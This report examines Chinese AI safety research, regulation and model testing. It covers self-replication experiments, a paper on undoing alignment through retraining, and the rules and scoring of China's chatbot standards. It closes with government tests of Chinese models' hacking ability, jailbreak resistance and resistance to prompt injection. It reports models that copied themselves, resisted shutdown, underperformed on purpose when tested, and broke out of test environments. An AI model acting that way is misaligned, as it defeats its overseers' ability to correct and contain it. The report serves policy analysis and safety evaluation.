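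The test showed that both Llama and Qwen could copy themselves, but it had too few trials to establish that Qwen was better at it. The true success rates could be anywhere from about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen. OpenAI and Google had reported low self-replication risk for their own, more capable models, and the difference may come from how testers elicited the behavior. In a larger study in 2025, Pan's group found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one whose model had 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

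The first red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing is that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval. These agents had been told to copy themselves, however, so the main test measured whether they could do it rather than whether they were inclined to. They also had access to their own weights, and no security team was trying to stop them. A closed model running on a company's servers would first have to steal its weights, which is much harder.

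Jiaming Ji, Yaodong Yang and colleagues at Peking University studied why alignment is so easy to undo. Their paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text (pre-training) and then align it with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues treated the model as a way of compressing both sets of data, since a model that predicts a text well can be used to store it in less space. They then worked out how training the model further on other data affects how well it compresses each set.

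In their mathematical model, if the pre-training data is *k* times as large as the alignment data, further training damages the alignment about *k* times as fast as it damages what the model learned in pre-training. With *k* in the thousands, a little retraining could undo a lot of alignment while leaving the model's general knowledge almost intact.

The experiments fit this pattern. The researchers trained models to behave in a desired way, such as giving safe answers, and then retrained them on examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the models approached their behaviour before alignment. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. But the largest models in the size comparison had only about seven billion parameters, and the mathematics simplifies how real models learn, so the result may not hold exactly for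 a frontier model.

The finding matters most for open-weight models. It also helps explain the evidence in the International AI Safety Report that removing harmful material before training works better than adding defences afterwards. Retraining can't recover knowledge of how to make a weapon if the model never learned it.

In 2025, CAICT tested fifteen models for hallucination (stating false information as if it were true), and all of them hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to Jeffrey Ding in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so it can't be compared with results from other tests, but it can still help a hospital or bank decide how much human checking an AI system needs. Much Chinese safety work deals with everyday failures like this one, and such work is easier to share than research on weapons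 or hacking.

### What scientists and officials say about losing control

In 2024 Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Xue Lan and Yao were both co-authors of a 2024 article in *Science* that raised the possibility of an irreversible loss of human control.

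These scientists are prominent, but not everyone shares their views. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a 2025 report that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Fu Ying, who wants cooperation on catastrophic risks, disagrees with Yoshua Bengio about open-source models. She accepts that they may be easier to misuse but argues that their openness helps people find problems.

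Earlier official statements were vaguer. In a 2021 document, the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control but didn't say how. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, compared safety to the brakes on a car, which the driver needs to accelerate. According to AI Safety in China, he also called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. That March, China's ambassador in Washington said AI could open Pandora's box.

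In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official account warned of unprecedented risks and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. By September 2026 China's internet regulator had named loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats in its safety framework. During his visit to Washington that month, Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control.

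Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out his own list of six AI risks the same month, beginning with political security. He worried about hostile forces spreading fake videos and stirring up social divisions, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese technology, but did not propose slowing development.

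### Growing concern, or diplomacy and content control?

Some observers think Chinese concern about severe risks is real and growing. Singer and colleagues suggest that CnAISDA's experts may have influenced Xi's thinking, and they see the Politburo's specific proposals as a possible basis for regulation. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, makes a similar case in *Chinese AI*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that discusses national standards covering loss of control. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that by December 2026 it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

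Events in 2026 added support for this view. Wang and Gao (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, reported for the state broadcaster that one of the three themes of a forum in Shanghai that July was how to handle agents that escape control. Officials from UN bodies and people from leading AI companies attended. Concordia AI had already found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to the list of posts on its *AI Safety in China*. A Chinese organisation that wanted only to reassure foreigners would have little reason to publish that.

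Sceptics point out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises that AI will be *anquan* could mean safe from a rogue model, a cyberattack or criticism of the Party. Channing Lee, writing for SCSP, asks whose control Xi means by "human control". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that freer societies would consider parts of the Party's idea of safety unsafe.

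The sceptics also look at which institutions have power. The security services and the internet regulator want control of information, while the economic ministries want AI in use as quickly as possible. The national plan calls for more than 90% adoption of intelligent devices and agents by 2030. Lee thinks the scientists who worry about severe risks have much less authority than either group. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited Shanghai in July 2026 and found, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that laboratories treated safety mainly as compliance and that regulators cared more about content than about catastrophic misuse. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had likewise judged that academic debate had little influence on policy.

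Diplomacy gives China another reason to talk about safety. CnAISDA gave it a representative among the safety institutes just as the US government was losing interest in AI safety. Safety talks can also be part of a wider bargain. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by analysts at Fudan University, describes China as willing to discuss both AI safety and stable supply chains, and treats progress on chips as a test of sincerity in the AI talks. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

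Diplomacy cannot explain all of the evidence, though, because the Politburo's account and the regulator's framework were both for a Chinese audience. Content control doesn't explain why a laboratory would test whether models deceive their users or help people make weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes the Party's unwavering focus on information content, but it also finds growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version of the framework.

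The scientists' concern seems genuine and has reached official documents, but it has had much less effect on what the authorities require of developers. A foreign institute can work with the scientists without knowing what the leadership believes. A government that wants China to restrain its developers needs stronger evidence, such as a Chinese body with its own staff and the power to test unreleased models for severe risks and delay their release.

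## What do Chinese law and standards require of AI developers?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, can keep an AI product off the market. It requires companies to assess and register a chatbot before they open it to the public, but the assessment mostly concerns what the chatbot says. The official documents that deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control are mainly guidance.

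### One chatbot, from training data to release

The table shows the main rules that would apply at each step if a company in Hangzhou wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

| Step | Main rule | In force since | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the training data | National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | November 1, 2025 | Recommended |
| Testing the model | The same standard | November 1, 2025 | Recommended |
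| Assessment and filing with the CAC | Interim Measures on generative AI services | August 15, 2023 | Binding |
| Labelling what the model produces | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | September 1, 2025 | Binding |
| Dealing with illegal output | Interim Measures on generative AI services | August 15, 2023 | Binding |
| Reporting security incidents | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures | November 1, 2025 | Binding |

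Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Interim Measures are the central regulation and that the technical requirements turn them into practical steps. These requirements are a recommended standard, not law, but the standard states that it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering its chatbot.

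A company first samples each website or dataset it wants to train on. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), it must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". If 240 of 4,000 sampled posts (6%) from a forum broke the rules, the company could not use the forum at all. It samples each source again after collection and then filters everything. Finally, people check at least 4,000 items, and no more than 4% of these may break the rules.

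The company also needs people's consent to train on their personal information. If it uses foreign data, it must combine that data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. Workers who label examples for safety training must first pass an assessment, and someone else reviews each example.

After testing the model, the company files it with the CAC. The filing duty covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Filing works more like a licence than a simple notification, because officials can test the model themselves and ask for changes before they accept it.

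Once the chatbot is open to the public, the company must add labels that people can notice to its images, audio and video, such as a line of text on a picture, and hidden labels to the files' metadata. If the company finds the model producing illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter. The standard adds smaller duties. For example, if users switch off training on their conversations through a menu, the option should be at most four clicks from the main screen. The company should also watch for attacks on the model, suspend users who keep entering illegal content and repeat its safety assessment after every important update.

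### The numbers in the safety test

For the main test, the company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and must update it at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Kinds of risk | Minimum questions on each | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
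| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to grade, and at least 1,000 for automatic grading. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test uses the model's output before any filter has removed or changed it.

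A second test checks refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs. A chatbot that refused all questions on these topics would fail, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers.

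The standard sets the 90% pass mark in its main text but puts the sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods, which leaves more room to depart from them.

The pass marks also have a weakness, because they apply only to the total score. If a company wrote the minimum number of terrorism questions, the main test would include about 25 of them among its 1,000 questions, and the refusal test about 12 among its 300. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 97.5% and 96%, and pass both tests. An official would notice the pattern from reading the answers, but not from the scores alone.

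Chance has less effect on the result. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would pass a random 1,000-question test about one time in six, and a model at 85% would almost never pass.

### Political content and severe harm

Most of the detailed duties concern content that the authorities want to keep off the internet. Conventus Law compared an earlier draft of the requirements with China's general rules for online content and found that the two lists of prohibitions largely matched. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, attributes the standards to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET considers it unclear how far companies follow the standards.

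The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest are terrorism and harm to national security or to someone's physical health. The drafters left the others out even though they knew something about frontier risks. They included staff from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a Pan Xudong, who is probably the Fudan University scientist whose AI agents copied themselves.

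One kind of test can still serve both purposes. Suppose a tester finds that the chatbot will write a banned separatist pamphlet if the request is disguised as a scene in a novel. The tester can try the same disguise on a request for help with a nerve agent. If the developer trains the model to recognise the disguise, it may get better at refusing both requests. The requirement to watch for malicious inputs helps in the same way, since the same trick can get either kind of answer out of a model.

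Other parts of the standard transfer less well. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, but a dangerous chemistry question may use only ordinary laboratory vocabulary. Testers can check political content just by seeing how the model answers, but to find out whether it could help make a weapon or break into a computer, they need capability elicitation, which the standard does not require.

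### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework focuses much more on severe harm. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this version added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the risks it covers, responded to the spread of open-source models, and introduced a system for grading risks.

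Version 2.0 also added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang said the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and that the things to protect included humanity's long-term survival.

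The framework is guidance because it creates no offences or penalties, and a standards committee's recommendations are not law. Guidance is quicker to revise than law and less likely to slow companies down, but developers can ignore it unless a regulator makes the same idea binding.

On September 14, 2026, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which replaces version 2.0 and is more specific about how models misbehave. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and hacked real systems. It also says that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control. An appendix covers the risks of agents.

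The new framework identifies different weaknesses in open and closed models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. A closed model's rules are harder for outsiders to inspect. Both points would be familiar to a British or American safety researcher. But the framework is an industrial policy document as well as a safety one, since it also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk and calls innovation the first priority.

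Some of this guidance may become more binding. In July 2026 the authorities released a draft standard for classifying and grading the risks of AI applications (China Briefing, *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard*, 2026). Grading would let regulators demand more from a hospital's AI system than from a recipe app.

### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency planning

China also added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, the main statute for online security, in amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026. Legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for this, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The new Article 20 supports AI research and infrastructure and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

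Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law sets out what the state should promote, not what developers must do. AI Safety in China concluded that it added no new legal requirements. Other amendments matter more for companies' legal compliance. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes higher fines and a wider reach over conduct abroad, and Lusheng Law Firm's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed* gives the new maximum fine as 10 million yuan. These penalties apply to breaches of cybersecurity duties, and releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon is not automatically such a breach.

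Emergency planning has developed similarly. High-level plans for public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety by early 2025. Later that year a standards body issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. The binding rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents would cover a break-in at the chatbot company, but probably not a model that deceived its testers without damaging any system.

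### Rules adopted or planned in 2026

On July 15, 2026, interim measures from the CAC and four other departments came into force for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency reports that providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Providers must remind users that they are talking to an AI and warn those who seem to rely on it too much. The rules don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

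ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down their personalised agents the same day. The timing suggests the measures had an effect, though Doubao gave "product adjustment" as its reason. An industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought weak commercial prospects might also have contributed.

These rules deal with a serious harm, but not with agents that carry out tasks. In July, China approved work on a mandatory national standard for the basic security of agent applications, according to a weekly digest from a Chinese industrial cybersecurity research centre. The digest calls it the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world. The approval only starts the drafting, so developers have no new duty yet.

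The same digest reports that the National Development and Reform Commission promised on July 31 to speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could give the frameworks legal force, but the commission gave no date for it and wants it to balance development and safety.

In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the guidance applies existing laws. It helps people sue after they have been harmed, whereas a duty to test for rare but catastrophic failures would have to apply before anyone was hurt.

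### What the authorities enforce

The CAC enforces its content rules on a large scale. According to a CAC account carried by Xinhua, a campaign against abuses of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September 2, 2026.

The CAC published seven groups of example cases, including vulgar AI remakes of classic novels, invented disaster footage, fake celebrities, disturbing videos for children, automated comment accounts, and chatbots with sexual content. None concerns weapons, hacking or a model that escaped its operators' control. The CAC acted mostly against users, targeting about 20 accounts for every website or app.

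Regulators told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Wenxin to check their own models and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC also penalised the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. Apps that refuse to correct problems face penalties ranging from warnings and fines to closure.

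The police also bring cases. A June 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree lists five cases in Shanxi province against people who used AI to spread rumours, and another involving a fake police interview made to attract customers.

These cases show that Chinese regulators can move quickly against well-known companies. No published case appears to involve a developer that skipped tests for severe risks, so it is unclear how regulators would treat one. The CAC may raise such risks privately during filing, but outsiders cannot tell because it does not publish its test results or explain its decisions on individual models.

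### How the EU and the United States differ

The European Union places the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

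China's filing requirement is based on an AI service's influence on the public. The developer of a small chatbot with a large audience has to file in China but would face few of the EU's duties for advanced models. The developer of a very powerful model that the public cannot use may not have to file.

In the United States, the clearest legal duties come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and carries fines of up to $1 million. Federal testing by CAISI has relied largely on agreements with companies.

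China controls market access more strictly than the EU or California, neither of which requires a company to register a chatbot with the government before release. The European and Californian rules address catastrophic harm more directly. A Chinese company that sells its model in Europe may have to satisfy both Chinese and European rules, and much of the testing for one would not count for the other.

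### Open-weight and internal models

The Chinese standard applies to companies that provide a service to the public through an app or a programming interface. Publishing a model's weights does not clearly count as providing such a service. If the Hangzhou company released its weights and also ran a chatbot, it would have to file the chatbot. Another company that built a public chatbot on the same weights would have to file its own. Neither filing would restrict what someone abroad did with a downloaded copy.

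Under the standard, providers of models that run on a user's own phone or computer should include a content filter, keep safety logs and send security updates when the device is online. This works for an official app, where the provider controls the software, but a user who downloads only the model's weights can leave the filter out.

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the filing system does not cover models that a company uses only internally. This spares universities and factories much paperwork, but it also exempts the stage at which a frontier developer first learns what a new model can do. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released. If a Chinese company's unreleased model did the same, the authorities could use cybersecurity law against the company afterwards,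 but the filing rules would not have required the company to test the model beforehand.

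## What do Chinese AI companies do about safety, and what do tests of their models show?

Chinese law does not clearly require a developer to test an unreleased model for severe risks, so most of what companies do about those risks is voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen companies promised to test their models and be more open about them, but they have published few results. Most of the public evidence comes from outsiders, mainly the American, British and Japanese institutes. Their 2026 tests found that the best Chinese models were some months behind the American ones at hacking, and that safeguards did little to stop a user who wanted help with hacking.

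### What 17 companies promised

Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese frontier developer to make the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the others did not necessarily stay away for lack of interest, and many of them signed a Chinese version seven months later.

The China AI Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, the signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. Baidu and Huawei also signed. The companies promise to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. The main Chinese promises do not include the hardest one made in Seoul, which was to withhold a model whose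 risks are intolerable.

Some Chinese companies have since signed the Seoul text as well. The British government updated its list of signatories in February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies on it, including the developer MiniMax.

There seems to be no public audit of whether the 17 companies have kept their commitments. Outsiders can't see whether a company has a safety team or how thoroughly it tests its models, but they can see what it publishes, and that record is poor. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for under 4% of the releases it counted. That figure may make the companies look more careless than they are, because many of the releases were probably minor variants that didn't need a full set of tests. Even so, a reader who wants to know how a particular Chinese model behaves in safety tests will usually find nothing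 from its developer.

### What developers disclosed about their 2026 models

| Developer and model | What the developer disclosed about severe risks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (spring) | Scores for general ability; reportedly tests for severe risks but does not publish the results |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 (June) | No results for hacking, agent security or safeguards |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking scores, a warning, and a delay before releasing the weights |
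| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removal of cyberattack material from training, and the effect on a hacking score |

Z.ai changed its practice most. In June it released GLM-5.2 without publishing any results from hacking tests. In August it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to trusted users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai can enforce that limit on its own servers but not on downloaded copies of the model.

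The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. It says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and the company did not present that ability as something it had set out to build. This disclosure is useful because it suggests that a developer can get a strong hacking model just by training a model to program better.

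Disclosures like these also help to sell models, since customers may read high scores as proof of quality. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. These scores measure what a model can do, but not how often it refuses to do it, and results on refusals are much rarer.

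Alibaba signed the 2024 commitments but is harder to assess, because CAISI has published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai but apparently none of Alibaba's.

### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is the most developed Chinese method for deciding when a model is too dangerous. It covers deliberate misuse, loss of control, accidents and harm to society. Under the framework, evaluators should consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make that harm possible. For example, a model that can write malware poses a different risk on an isolated laboratory computer than on the open internet.

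The framework sets two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should add safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, release, or both. The framework is voluntary, and these steps are close to what the Seoul commitments ask of companies.

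The laboratory applied the thresholds to Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models were in it for deception and self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

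Those results are out of date, especially the one on cyberattacks. A new edition in February 2026 used harder hacking scenarios and tested whether agents become less safe as they build their own memory and tools. It also tried countermeasures, which reduced several of the risks. But GLM-5.3 came out six months later, and a model that builds working attacks on its own would be a much better test of where the Shanghai lines are.

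### How CAISI measures a Chinese model

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025. In September of that year, its first report compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't describe current ones.

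The 2026 reports concentrate on how far Chinese models are behind. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

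p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as high, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI converted the gap to time by finding an American model that had performed similarly to DeepSeek's, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

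By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was only about two months behind. The two sides had chosen different tests. On mathematics and science questions, the model was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6. The size of the gap therefore depends on the task, and a company that wants help with mathematics might not notice one.

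The table sets out the four Chinese models that CAISI tested in 2026.

| Model | Report | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | About 8 months behind the American frontier | Not part of this report |
| GLM-5.2 | July | Similar to GPT-5.2, then about 6 months old | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but no exploit-building tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July, with UK AISI | Well behind the best American models at hacking | Did not stop it attempting attacks |
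| GLM-5.3 | September | The most capable open-weight model at hacking | Weak in a competitor's tests |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most comprehensive of these reports, and its findings on safety are mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

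GLM-5.2 did better on agent security, or resistance to instructions hidden in emails and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks that CAISI developed itself took longer to work on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but less time than on the closed American models. A business choosing an open-weight model to read its email would find these results more useful than the hacking scores.

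### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the top American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not name the American models, as Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

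The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the American models finished it in six and seven. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between one and six, though the average number of steps is better evidence of a gap. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. Even a single success matters, though, because a criminal with a downloaded model can repeat the attack as many times as they can afford.

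Three weeks after that report, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in a test by Japan AISI, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It reached the most serious level, which includes running code of the attacker's choice, on eight flaws, while Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. All 41 tasks cost about $679 in estimated usage fees.

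Japan AISI warned against reading too much into this result. The test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the barriers that a real browser puts around it. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training, and the test does not show that it can find new flaws. Irregular, a security research firm, used longer, multi-stage simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

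Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that result, but it is probably right about the model because it fits CAISI's finding that the previous model never refused to build an attack. The result is weaker evidence about whether Z.ai's two-week delay achieved anything on the company's own service.

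CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. Only Z.ai's own tests could have affected that release. The governments' findings on Kimi K3, by contrast, came out while Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 while "deliberately limiting its ability to carry out cyberattacks" (China Daily, *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*, 2026). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

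Moonshot gave up a real advantage with the removal, since GLM-5.3 had just attracted attention with a high hacking score. The effect is also larger than it first looks, because the share of the test the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The removal is good evidence that a leading Chinese developer will give up some ability for safety without a law requiring it.

The removal did much less to protect against hackers, though. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

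One likely reason is that hacking and programming overlap. A model that can read a large program, find out why it crashes and repair it already has much of the skill needed to exploit the crash. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 supports this explanation. A developer could remove more of a model's hacking ability by training it on less code, but few customers would want that model.

The timing of the removal may matter as well. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot could not have removed anything that Kimi K3 had already learned from its main body of text. The International AI Safety Report's evidence for filtering concerns material kept out of a model's training entirely. If Moonshot filtered only the later training, a user may be able to restore the lost ability with little retraining.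 An outside institute could check this by retraining a copy on a small amount of hacking material and measuring how fast the score recovers. According to NIST's list, CAISI's newest published test of a Chinese model is still its test of GLM-5.3.

The score also covers only hacking. It doesn't show whether the model refuses malicious requests, helps with biological weapons or deceives its testers.

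### Why safety rankings disagree

Rankings of AI companies and models often put them in different orders because they measure different things.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the D range, as were the American companies Meta and xAI. The grades depend heavily on what a company publishes, so a company that tests carefully in private will do badly. The grades also predate every model in the table of CAISI's tests.

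Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform scores models instead of companies, and a company's openness does not affect the scores. It tests models in four areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. Concordia's finding that safety against loss of control is stagnating comes from this platform.

CAISI does not rank models by overall safety. It mainly compares their abilities, and a model that scores high on hacking is more useful to customers but also a greater risk to everyone else.

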